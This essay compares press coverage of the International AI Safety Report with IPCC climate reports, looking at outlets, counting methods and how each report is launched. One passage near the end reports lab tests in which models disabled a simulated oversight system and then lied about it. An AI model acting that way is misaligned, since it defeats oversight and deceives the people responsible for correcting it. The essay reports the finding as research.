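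In Germany, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* presented the report as a news story, with a headline stating firmly that existing AI safety practices are insufficient. The article, which heise also published in English, is a solid summary and includes findings that the Guardian's list omits, such as that dependence on AI tools may weaken critical thinking. But it ends by saying that the report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better institutions, which Bengio's team had described as ways for societies to become more resilient. Like the caption writer at Free Malaysia Today, heise presented a survey of evidence as a set of demands.

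Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* leads with uncertainty, as the magazine's earlier stories had. Its introduction resembles the one from January 2025 and again lists the environment among the report's subjects, probably because the magazine reused an old sentence. Bengio's team had dropped environmental impact from the 2026 edition.

It is unclear whether the BBC, NPR, *Time*, the *New York Times*, or newspapers in India, China and France ran their own stories on the 2026 edition. It is also unclear whether the BBC, Reuters, *Time* or the *New York Times* did so for the January 2025 edition. One long article in any of these could have reached more people than all of the trade press together, so the Guardian may be prominent here partly because its articles are easier to find.

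### Journalism and professional commentary

Much of what was published about the AI report consisted of notes that law firms and compliance companies wrote for clients and potential clients, rather than journalism. A law firm that advises on AI regulation will cover an official report more or less automatically to show that it keeps up, whereas a newspaper drops a subject that bores its readers.

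Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, published a summary of the 2026 edition that is longer than the Guardian's and follows the report's structure, from capabilities to safeguards. It recommends the report to in-house lawyers. It also includes a study finding that the Guardian's seven takeaways leave out: doctors' tumour detection rate was 6 percent lower after several months of using AI assistance during colonoscopies.

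The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin began its coverage of the interim report with the IPCC, and said the British and South Korean governments appeared to be trying to emulate the climate panel. It also quoted the chief scientist of Australia's national science agency, who called the report "brave and insightful". Lawyers seem to have taken more interest in the comparison with the IPCC than journalists did. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* summarised the January 2025 edition for compliance staff.

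Trade reporters and editors decide what is news for readers who already have a professional interest. *Security Management*, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS International, picked out a problem in the 2026 edition: researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws by publishing their results. A general newspaper would be unlikely to cover this. By contrast, Electronic Specifier's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in new report* is a light rewrite of the government's May 2024 press release. On some trade sites, it is hard to tell a trade story from a reposted release.

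Charities and other non-profit groups also circulate the findings. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a civil society summary, wrongly says that governments and international organisations nominated all of the roughly 100 experts, as the British government did in 2025.

The table sorts the coverage by type. Reprints count with the story they reproduce.

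| Edition | General and business news | Trade and specialist press | Professional notes, summaries and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Landi; The Canadian Press; Hemmadi; as background, Associated Press and The Star | Computer Weekly; The Wire Report | Gilbert + Tobin; GovTech Review; Electronic Specifier; DevelopmentAid |
| First full report, January 2025 | Associated Press; Milmo and a second Guardian story; Clarke; Free Malaysia Today; The Philippine Star | Computer Weekly; Silicon Republic; Information Age; Lowey; TechRadar | Global Relay |
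| Key updates, October and November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | PR Newswire |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Milmo | heise online; Computer Weekly; ASIS International | Inside Privacy; CADE; PR Newswire |

Coverage in the first column looks strongest for January 2025, with at least six separate stories, though two of them were about an interview and a speech that Bengio gave a week after the release. The column has one story for 2026. Others may well exist, but there is no evidence yet that the second full edition got more general press coverage than the first.

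### A few reporters and one chairman

Some journalists and outlets covered more than one edition. Milmo wrote the Guardian's lists for both full editions. Computer Weekly covered both full editions and the interim report. The Associated Press mentioned the interim report in passing and covered the first full edition at length. Other outlets republished some of this coverage. For example, AP stories ran in outlets in Detroit, Idaho and the insurance industry. Republication increased the number of outlets carrying the news, but not the number of journalists who had read the report to cover it.

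Wikipedia's editors had the same small amount of press coverage to draw on. In a copy of their article, *International AI Safety Report*, the first six references are the government's announcement, Computer Weekly, a security trade magazine, a legal website and two general news outlets, the Guardian and Sky News. The seventh is the report itself.

The little continuity in the coverage came from its focus on Bengio. The Logic put his name in its headline in 2024, Sky News called him a godfather of AI in 2025, and the Guardian quoted him in 2026 saying that AI companions had "spread like wildfire". The Associated Press illustrated its January 2025 story with a photograph of him at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and The Logic had already used a picture from that event, by the same photographer, in May 2024. A news desk that needs someone to quote about a document by a hundred experts will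 naturally go to the chair, who is well known and gives clear answers.

Bengio's visibility helped the report, since the coverage from 5 February 2025 onwards might not have existed without him. But he expresses more worry than the report does, and when he gave his own opinions in Paris, headline and caption writers attributed them to the report, which carefully records that experts disagree. The interviews with Seoighe and Fox show that journalists would speak to other contributors when they had a local reason to.

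Journalists also used the report as supporting material. In May 2024 the news agencies cited it as background to the Seoul summit, and in February 2025 Sky News used it to explain who Bengio was. In 2026 Milmo used the previous edition as a baseline for how much deepfakes had improved. This last use is the closest to how reporters treat an IPCC assessment, as a known reference point for later news, but the story was about the next edition of the same report.

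## How large is the gap, and how well can it be measured?

There appears to be no published count of the press coverage of any edition of the AI report, whether from its secretariat, from researchers using news databases such as GDELT and Media Cloud, or from companies such as NewsWhip. There also appear to be no published figures for Google searches or Wikipedia page views. Any claim that IPCC reports get ten or a hundred times as much coverage is therefore a guess, because there is no count for the AI report to compare with the IPCC's totals.

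Unlike the IPCC, the AI report has no member governments to send press coverage totals to. If British press officers monitor its coverage, as press officers usually do, they don't seem to have released the results.

Some of the missing numbers would take an afternoon to produce. Wikipedia publishes daily views for each of its articles, including the one called *International AI Safety Report*. That article's first reference was retrieved on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the first full edition came out, so the article may have been created too late to show interest in that launch, but it could show interest in the February 2026 one. Google Trends would help less. It plots searches relative to the highest point on the graph instead of giving counts, and someone who heard about the report on the radio would be more likely to type "AI report" or "Bengio" than the full title. Searches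 for the IPCC are easier to track because the abbreviation is short and nearly always means the climate panel.

### What surveys of AI news can show

General surveys of AI news don't supply the missing data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission and the European Parliament, analysed 293,729 articles published by mainstream outlets between January 2022 and July 2025. It used software to group each month's articles by similarity, and listed the main groups for the busiest months and for early 2025. The AI report doesn't appear in the list for January 2025, which includes the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost model, the American "Stargate" infrastructure project and a soldier who used ChatGPT to plan an explosion in Las Vegas, or in the list for February, which includes the Paris summit.

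The International AI Safety Report's absence from the monthly topic lists is weak evidence that the press ignored it. The report came out on 29 January, so it had three days to appear in that month's groups, and the lists leave out many smaller topics. The search terms matter more, because Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues looked for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in the headline or roughly the first 300 characters, whereas Bengio's team writes about "general-purpose AI". The Associated Press story, the most widely reprinted on that edition, used the team's phrase in its headline, so it may not be in the data.

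*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the media-monitoring company CARMA, covers the first half of 2026, which includes the launch of the report's second full edition. The headlines it highlights are about the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, the Pope on AI-directed warfare and the chatbot Grok, not the report. But the study evaluated only 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets, an average of 12 per outlet over six months. This must be a small sample of what those outlets published about AI, and it could easily miss coverage of a report launched on a single day.

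### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would search the same outlets for both reports, because news databases differ greatly in size. The OECD's AI incident monitor scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. The Media and Climate Change Observatory follows 131 newspapers, broadcasters and other outlets, according to CU Boulder (2026).

One student project shows how much the counting method can matter. In *How I analyzed two months of climate change coverage*, Hentz searched Media Cloud for stories containing "climate change" and "report" from 8 October to 1 December 2018, a period that included the release of both SR15 and the United States' National Climate Assessment. Removing irrelevant stories cut the results in half, to about 650. The IPCC counted 20,800 for SR15 alone, over less than half the time. The two counts could both be correct, even though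 the IPCC's is 32 times as large. If a researcher counted the AI report's coverage using Hentz's method and compared the result with the IPCC's figure for SR15, the difference in method alone could produce an enormous gap.

The list of outlets also has to stay the same over the years. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *1.5 to Stay Alive* (2018) bases its October 2018 figures on 62 newspapers in 35 countries, less than half the number of outlets the observatory follows now. Many newspapers have also shrunk. In Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025), Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher at the University of Zurich, pointed out that raw counts take no account of how many articles a paper publishes on all subjects. If a paper halves both its total output and its climate stories, the raw count drops by half even though climate's share of its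 coverage is unchanged.

Climate Matters' *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany* deals with that problem by measuring coverage as a share of all articles. But shares and counts can move in opposite directions. The OECD notes that media coverage of AI incidents has been growing while shrinking as a proportion of AI news. A comparison of the two reports' press coverage should give both shares and counts.

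Search terms need to be chosen as carefully as outlets. The first version of the AI report was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, so a search for the current title would miss most of the coverage from May 2024. A search for "Bengio" would find those stories along with unrelated interviews he gave. Each language also needs its own search terms. Climate researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Rogelio Fernández Reyes of the University of Seville, who works on the observatory's data, told Report Earth that adding phrases such as "climate crisis" to the usual two search terms changed the count for Spanish newspapers by 11.9 percent.

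The first three days after release would be a sensible time window. Axios used it to compare three IPCC releases, and for all three main editions of the AI report it ends before the summit that followed. Google searches would require a different window. *Which audiences are talking about the new IPCC climate report?* (2021), by the audience analysis company Pulsar, found that search interest in the August 2021 report was still growing as social media posts tailed off. The day of the week also matters. The interim report came out on a Friday, followed by two slow news days, while SR15 and the 2021 report both came out on a Monday.

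Reprints also make coverage harder to count. In February 2026 a Vietnamese news site ran the announcement from PR Newswire as an article, and a database could count it as a news story. The IPCC's totals have a related problem, because it assigned most wire-service articles about SR15 to the United States, which probably helped put that country at the top of its list. A fair count would give separate totals for distinct stories, reprints and press releases. Counting different headlines, as the IPCC did in 2019, removes only some of the reprints, since editors often put a new headline on an agency's text.

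Even a perfect count of stories would not measure how prominently editors placed them. Climate coverage in 2018 peaked on 8 October, the day the IPCC released SR15, but Media Matters (2018) found that most of the 50 largest American newspapers did not mention the report on their homepages that morning.

### Why a busy subject hides a spike

Measuring the gap also requires a baseline level of coverage for each subject, and those baselines have diverged. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon used Media Cloud to compare mentions of AI and climate change in more than 1,600 English-language outlets. Mentions of AI surged in 2025, while climate change received little attention. According to CU Boulder, climate coverage fell 14 percent that year. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (2026) found that newspapers worldwide ran 31 percent less climate coverage in February 2026, when the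 second full edition of the AI report came out, than a year earlier.

Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the number of New York Times articles mentioning climate change fell from 646 in October 2021 to 221 in January 2026, or about seven a day. Data from Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues give a rough idea of the scale of AI coverage. They found fewer than 1,000 articles a month in 2022, so the other 31 months in their data must average about 300 articles a day, counting only articles that contain the narrow set of phrases they searched for.

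In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a fixed group of outlets normally runs 400 climate stories and 6,000 AI stories a day. Each daily total normally varies by 10 percent in either direction. A climate report produces 300 extra stories on the day it comes out, and an AI report released on another day also produces 300.

| Hypothetical figures | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stories on a usual day | 400 | 6,000 |
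| Extra stories on release day | 300 | 300 |
| Rise on release day | 75% | 5% |
| Normal daily swing, in stories | 40 | 600 |
| Rise in the total for a 30-day month | 2.5% | 0.2% |

In this example, each report received 300 new stories. That is more than seven times the normal swing in climate coverage, so the climate report would stand out clearly on a graph. It is half the normal swing in AI coverage, so an analyst with only the daily totals could not tell the AI report's release day from any other. The AI report would need 4,500 extra stories to lift AI coverage by 75 percent.

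The percentage is therefore a fair measure of how much a report stands out from other news on its subject, but not of whether journalists neglected the AI report. The same number of stories about an IPCC report would produce a larger percentage rise today than in 2021, because there is now less other climate news.

The rise in a subject's total coverage can also understate how many stories a report received. Max Boykoff, who leads the observatory, suggested to Report Earth that outlets may be moving coverage around within "a finite news hole". If an AI reporter spends a day on Bengio's report, some other AI story probably goes unwritten, so total AI coverage rises by less than the number of stories about the report, and might not rise at all. A good comparison would therefore start with the stories that name the report and use the rise in the total as a second measure.

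The bottom row of the table shows the effect of using monthly data. Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues (2026) offer free monthly figures on climate coverage through July 2026, which would supply a baseline for any recent IPCC release. But a burst of coverage lasting a few days almost disappears in a monthly total, even for climate. The 43 percent rise in October 2018 is therefore more impressive than it first seems, although the low September figure exaggerates it. Coverage in September had fallen 8.5 percent from August, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Monthly Summaries* (2018). Measured from August, the October rise is about 31 percent. An average of several earlier months would be a safer baseline than any one of them.

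### How sure can anyone be?

It is fairly certain that IPCC reports get more press coverage than the International AI Safety Report. The 2019 land report had the fewest articles of any IPCC release with a worldwide count, and it still produced 2,363 different headlines in a week. The January 2025 edition of the AI report has the strongest known coverage of any edition, with about a dozen separate news and trade stories, plus reprints. It would match the land report only if there were well over 2,000 more headlines that are hard to find online.

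Many more headlines could exist, because broadcasts and paywalled articles are hard to find, stories in Hindi or Chinese rarely turn up in English searches, and agency copy can run automatically on hundreds of sites. A few hundred missing headlines would not be surprising, but two thousand would be, and the AI report would need far more than that to match SR15 or the 2021 report.

The IPCC count of 2,363 comes from software that monitors outlets across the world, while the AI report's count of a dozen is a minimum based on stories that were easy to find. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't give a reliable measure of the gap. Hentz's search shows how far two methods can differ even on the same IPCC report. The AI report very probably gets less coverage than a typical IPCC release, but it is much less certain whether the difference is tenfold or several hundredfold.

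The gap in audience response is less certain than the gap in press coverage, including which report drew more. One widely shared item can account for much of the response, as the BBC's story on SR15 may have done. A single popular video of Bengio warning about superintelligence could in principle have given an edition of the AI report a larger response than the land report. There is no sign that this happened, but it is hard to rule out without interaction figures for any edition.

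A small study could overturn the premise that IPCC reports in general get much more coverage. A researcher would search a fixed list of outlets in several languages for the three days from 29 January 2025 and the three days from 8 August 2019, then remove reprints and press releases. If the AI report had as many distinct stories as the land report, its coverage would be about the same as that of a less-covered IPCC report, and the supposed gap would be between SR15 and nearly everything else. If it had half as many, there would still be a gap, but it would need little explanation because the AI series was then on its first full edition.

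## Are the AI report's findings harder to turn into headlines?

The gap may be partly because the IPCC's findings suit newspapers better. SR15 contained a temperature limit and a set of dates, while the AI report covered many separate risks and reported that experts disagreed about the gravest of them. But the two best-known phrases about IPCC reports came from outside the IPCC. A newspaper worked out "12 years", and a politician supplied "code red for humanity". The AI report also contained more usable figures than its headlines suggest.

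### How 2030 became "12 years"

The IPCC's *Headline Statements* for SR15 states that warming is likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at the current rate. In modeled scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C, or overshoot it only slightly, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, meaning that people then remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. In scenarios that hold warming below 2°C, emissions fall by about 25 percent by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

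In the first statement, 2030 is the earliest year in a 22-year range, and in the second it is a checkpoint on a route that ends around 2050. Neither makes it a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. But 2030 was 12 years away, and Watts (2018) presented it as a deadline in the Guardian article *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*. Painter, Marshall and Leitzell (2024), in *Communicating climate futures*, trace the deadline to the 45 percent figure. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, traces it to both that figure and another statement, probably the one about when warming would reach 1.5°C.

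Other outlets described the IPCC's 2018 report in their own words. Carbon Brief's *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018), a round-up of that day's press, quotes the Washington Post saying the world had "barely 10 years to get climate change under control" and the BBC calling the report "the final call". The New York Times wrote of changing the world economy at unprecedented speed and scale, although the IPCC's headline statement calls the scale unprecedented, but not necessarily the speed. In The Guardian's live blog, *IPCC climate change report calls for urgent action* (2018), the summary at one point said the world had 12 years to "avoid catastrophic environmental breakdown".

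The activist groups Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement adopted the 12-year claim, as did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. According to *Communications*, the claim's spread was arguably one of the greatest political effects of any IPCC report.

Several prominent climate scientists objected that the climate has no cliff edge 12 years away. Amanda Maycock, an IPCC author, made a similar point about the 1.5°C limit in 2021, telling the BBC that it mattered politically but that the climate would not suddenly turn catastrophic beyond it. The researchers Boykoff and Pearman worried instead that a deadline frightens people and makes them disengage.

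The Guardian's number had a basis in SR15, which supported saying that the world had 12 years to cut emissions almost in half if it wanted to stay within 1.5°C. The headline misled by dropping that condition and adding "catastrophe". The article itself was more careful, warning that even half a degree beyond 1.5°C would significantly worsen drought, floods, heat and poverty. The IPCC never issued an official clarification. *Communications* describes its dilemma as whether to try to take back control of the story or accept that authors lose control of a text once they publish it. The critics seem right about the wording, but SR15 did support the urgency.

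The countdown had largely disappeared from the press by the next round of reports. Painter and colleagues, all three of whom had worked for the IPCC, read 252 articles on the three working group reports of 2021 and 2022. The articles came from Reuters and from outlets in Britain, the United States, India and Africa, and appeared in the first two or three days after each report. The researchers looked for "hard deadlines", meaning a date or number of years combined with language such as "doom" or "catastrophe". They found one in 22 articles, but seven of those mentioned the deadline only to reject it, which left 15, or 6 percent of the sample. Softer either-or language, such as a closing window of opportunity, appeared in 70 articles.

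Reporters could still turn a date into a false deadline. In April 2022 the BBC and the Guardian reported that emissions had to peak by 2025 at the latest, which could sound like permission to let them rise for three more years. The BBC later clarified that cuts needed to start immediately.

### Where "code red" came from

The IPCC's August 2021 report had a simpler main finding. Its *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* begins by calling it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. It adds that climate change already affects weather extremes in every region, that many changes will be irreversible for centuries to millennia, and that warming will pass both 1.5°C and 2°C this century without deep cuts in emissions. It does not include a countdown or the phrase "code red".

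António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supplied the phrase "code red for humanity" in a statement on the day of the report's release. In the full text, published in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls Latest IPCC Climate Report 'Code Red for Humanity'*, he also demands an end to new coal plants after 2021 and to all new fossil fuel exploration. The IPCC does not make such demands. Guterres had earlier called SR15 "an ear-splitting wake-up call" in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* (Guterres, 2018).

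The BBC's *Climate change: IPCC report is 'code red for humanity'* shows how the phrase became associated with the science. The story attributes the words to the UN chief only in its third sentence, so someone who saw just the headline could easily have taken them for the scientists' own.

Further down, the same BBC story quotes Malte Meinshausen, an IPCC author, who said the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was the middle of 2034, but that the uncertainty was huge and ranged "between now and never". That quotation could have produced a very different headline, and much of the coverage of the AI report began with remarks like it. The BBC didn't have to open with the uncertainty because it had a finding that was certain.

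### How the IPCC expresses doubt

IPCC authors are unsure about a great deal, but they have a standard vocabulary for saying so. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, and the terms in the SR15 statements come from the same system.

*Confidence* describes how far the authors trust a finding. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these they choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". A confidence level is a judgement and not a probability. *Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a fixed meaning:

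| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

When the IPCC wrote that warming was "likely" to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, it meant a chance of roughly two in three or better. Reporters can copy such terms directly. The BBC told readers in 2021 that human influence was "very likely" the main cause of retreating glaciers, and put "90%" in brackets. When the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, as they did with "unequivocal".

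The AI report's key findings don't carry certainty labels like the IPCC's. Adding them would help reporters pick out the firmest findings, but would help little with the most contested one, "loss of control," in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way of regaining it. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. If these experts used words as the IPCC does, their estimates would range from close to zero to more than 66 percent.

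Mastrandrea and colleagues advise against forcing such a spread into a single number. They say that authors should state when evidence is limited and agreement is low, and should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. An IPCC team assessing loss of control might well have written "limited evidence, low agreement", which is no easier to put in a headline than what Bengio's team wrote.

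### Twelve messages in April 2022

Like the AI report, the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions had many messages to convey. In *The IPCC in the hybrid public sphere*, Wetts, Painter and Loy studied which of them appeared in the news and on social media. They identified 12 official priority messages from the press release, the press conference, the headline statements and the IPCC's social media posts. They then searched for these messages in 66 articles that more than 20 popular British and American news sites published from 4 to 6 April, and in 56 of the most popular posts on Facebook and Twitter. They recorded whether each message appeared and whether it was dominant, meaning that it was in the headline or the first five sentences or ran strongly through the whole article.

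Keating (2025), in *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to ‘solutions-based reporting’*, gives the results. Of the 66 articles:

- 70 percent mentioned that options exist to reduce emissions
- 67 percent mentioned the need for a major shift to renewable energy
- 63 percent mentioned the need for a substantial reduction in fossil fuels
- 54 percent mentioned the need to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

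The messages about industry, cities, buildings and finance for poorer countries got the least attention. Painter told Keating that online articles have little space, so journalists chose the key findings and the controversial ones. The IPCC itself was the source of 57 percent of the doubts that articles raised about particular solutions.

On social media, by contrast, about 60 percent of the posts had themes that matched none of the IPCC's messages, and around half mentioned no solutions. The posts were more about how dire the threat was and how hopeless people felt.

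A long list of messages therefore does not prevent faithful coverage. But the 12 messages were easier to cover because they all concerned one task. A reporter could combine the first three in a single sentence about replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy. Sigourney Luz, the communications manager for the 2022 report, said it was difficult to determine how much the IPCC's publicity shaped the articles. A report about cutting emissions would naturally produce stories on that subject even without the publicity. The sample is also small, at about three articles per site, which Painter attributed largely to a muted response from the media.

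### Many risks and no common measure

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* opens with nine key findings. Some are firm, such as that AI capabilities had increased rapidly and that several harms were already well established, including scams, sexual images of people made without their consent, and biased outputs. Others are about what remains unknown, such as whether future progress will be slow or extremely fast. Some experts thought the risks of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others expected harm across society within a few years. One finding is a list of questions that researchers would like to answer.

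Another key finding is the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about its risks takes time to gather. A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for proof may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to do anything. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the whole report aims to help policymakers with this dilemma. Companies faced a version of it in 2025, when several added safeguards against biological weapons to new models before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

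The evidence dilemma is probably the AI report's most useful idea for a minister, but it describes a difficult choice rather than an event, and no headline on either edition appears to have used it. Governments could use SR15's figure for 2030 to judge roughly when it would be too late to meet one agreed goal. They face a dilemma with AI because nobody can tell them when it would be too late to act.

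The number of risks the AI report covers makes its findings even harder to turn into headlines. The 2025 edition has separate sections on 13 risks, from fake content to copyright infringement, and the narrower 2026 edition has eight. No single number could meaningfully cover deepfakes, unemployment and biological weapons. By contrast, the IPCC found in 2021 that many changes in the climate, including heatwaves, heavy rain and the loss of Arctic sea ice, grow in direct relation to global warming, so "1.5°C" can stand for all of them.

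The 1.5°C limit also had a political origin. Governments put it in the Paris Agreement in 2015, and three years later SR15 assessed what it would take to meet it. No comparable limit exists for AI, and the 2025 edition leaves open which risk thresholds should trigger action.

### What reporters took instead

Without a number or a date to report, reporters chose the most alarming or most familiar risks. The Associated Press opened its January 2025 story with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* lists the same three dangers in the same order, in a sentence about the worst possible outcomes. According to the preceding sentence, such risks depend on how fast AI progresses, how developers and regulators respond, and how well countries cooperate. The Philippine Star's headline combined child sexual abuse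 material, which the 2025 edition treats as an established harm, with existential threats, on which the experts were deeply divided.

The Guardian's 2026 headline mentioned deepfakes and AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional conversation. These belong to the first and last of the eight risks in that year's edition. Neither is among the seven key developments that Bengio and colleagues list at the front of the report. The article itself was closer to the report, since about half of its takeaways correspond to items on that list.

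Deepfakes and AI companions are easy to picture, but the evidence about their harms is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-generated content used for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse, but little systematic data on how common they are. Some companion apps have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on social health. In a survey of 404 regular users, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing. A journalist can write a headline about the spread of companions without settling whether they do harm.

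Reporters who conveyed more of the report's uncertainty wrote less dramatic stories. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that malicious use was hard to assess because data was lacking, and that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. This was accurate, but an editor at a general newspaper might reasonably have doubted that it was news.

Disagreement can make a headline, such as "No expert consensus on AI risks" in Canadian coverage of the interim report in May 2024. It is harder to use again a year later because continued disagreement is not news, whereas another year of warming at least produces new figures.

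### The figures that were there

It would be wrong to conclude that the AI report offered nothing to count. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier
- the length of task that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019
- in one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software
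- at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week
- on one online labour platform, writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2 percent four months after the release of ChatGPT.

The first two figures are consistent, since something that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year. Half an hour is four doublings away from an eight-hour working day, so an editor could have turned them into a countdown and written that AI would be able to do a full day's programming in a little over two years. This would have been the same kind of arithmetic as "12 years", and open to a similar objection, because it would have treated a trend as a finding about the future. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

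The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also included a projection for a specific year. If trends continued, developers would by 2030 be training some models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest model of 2023. The report described experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company responded by raising its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

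The 2026 edition also contains anecdotes suited to headlines. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, an AI playing a game failed to answer another player and claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Most of these figures make weak headlines because they measure what AI can do or how many people use it, and a reader still has to work out why a half-hour programming task matters to anyone who doesn't write software. They also go out of date quickly, whereas newspapers have been able to use "1.5°C" for a decade. Bengio's team stopped writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI released results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note explaining that it had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself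 included, had until recently thought out of reach.

Bengio's team tried to make the uncertainty more concrete in 2026 by adding forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Coverage of the IPCC suggests that scenarios rarely get much attention in the news. Only 18 of the 252 articles that Painter and colleagues studied explained, even briefly, how the IPCC calculates its scenarios.

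Comparing the AI report's two full editions suggests that the findings were not the main obstacle to coverage. The second edition covered fewer risks than the first and was more careful to be specific, so it should have been easier to report, yet there is no sign that it got more general press coverage. This evidence is weak because nobody has counted the stories about either edition, and the two competed with different news. The IPCC's record also suggests this, since its 2021 report had no countdown in its headline statements but still got about three times as many articles as SR15.

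## How do the summaries and launches differ?

If the AI report contained findings that newspapers could use, the way those findings reached journalists may have limited their coverage. An IPCC release follows a fixed sequence that begins with governments and scientists agreeing on a summary and ends with dozens of scientists giving interviews. Bengio's team writes a shorter summary and chooses the wording itself, and the public record of its launches is mostly press releases.

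### How governments and authors agree a summary

Outside experts review every IPCC report in draft. Lynn and Peeva describe authors working through thousands of scientific papers and tens of thousands of review comments. Government delegates and the report's authors then meet for about a week to agree on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, a process called line-by-line approval. But governments accept the long report as a whole or, if it is a synthesis report, adopt it section by section.

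Governments usually change the wording of an IPCC summary during the approval session. When journalists quoted a draft of the land report in July 2019, the IPCC (2019) told them not to, because governments had yet to review the summary and would probably alter it.

Sessions also overrun. Delegates were due to finish the land report's summary on Tuesday 6 August 2019 but had to work through the night, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings. Journalists got the approved summary on Wednesday afternoon. The press release followed some hours later because the IPCC's press officers had to revise it first. The press conference was on Thursday morning.

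Nobody can change the text after approval, which makes it hard to explain in simpler language. Lynn and Peeva note that governments, and scientists who fear a loss of rigour, may complain when official materials paraphrase a summary instead of quoting it. But some of the vocabulary needs paraphrasing. When communication researchers at the University of Southern California tested eight common climate terms on a sample of Americans, some participants thought "adaptation" meant turning a book into a film and associated "sustainable development" with real estate.

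Headline statements were meant to help with this by gathering the main findings of a summary into a short narrative, still in approved language. Policymakers liked them, but many other readers found some of them obscure.

SR15 produced a better solution more or less by accident. At a meeting in Gaborone, Botswana, its authors practised for interviews, which forced them to put their findings in their own words. Over several rounds of training they settled on talking points such as "every half a degree matters" and "every year matters". The IPCC called this work "transformational". The talking points never went through approval themselves, but the IPCC found them fully consistent with the summary that governments later approved.

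### Release day in Incheon

The IPCC began publicising SR15 four weeks before its release. On 10 September 2018 it briefed French environmental journalists in Paris, and later that month it held remote briefings for the main international media, for German reporters and for foreign correspondents in South Korea. The briefings covered the report's main themes, so that editors would know what to expect. The IPCC couldn't reveal the findings because governments hadn't agreed on them yet.

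Governments approved the summary in Incheon, South Korea, on Saturday 6 October. Registered journalists then received it and the press release under an embargo until 10 a.m. on Monday. About 30 of them joined telephone briefings for Britain, Argentina, the United States, Australia and India, and Korean media had a separate briefing. This was the longest embargo the IPCC had tried, and nobody broke it. The IPCC said the embargo gave reporters time to write thoughtful articles and the authors a chance to rest.

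The IPCC streamed the 90-minute press conference live. The chair introduced the report, the six co-chairs of the working groups presented it, and journalists asked questions in the room or online. The BBC and the *New York Times* sent people to Incheon, while Reuters and the German news agency DPA used their correspondents in Korea.

IPCC speakers gave 157 interviews that day. The press team had told the media in advance who would be available, in which languages and on which subjects, and invited interview requests. Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, gave the most interviews, with only 16. By the end of October, journalists had quoted 50 different IPCC speakers, some of them more than 1,000 times. The AI report's speakers have been Bengio and a handful of others.

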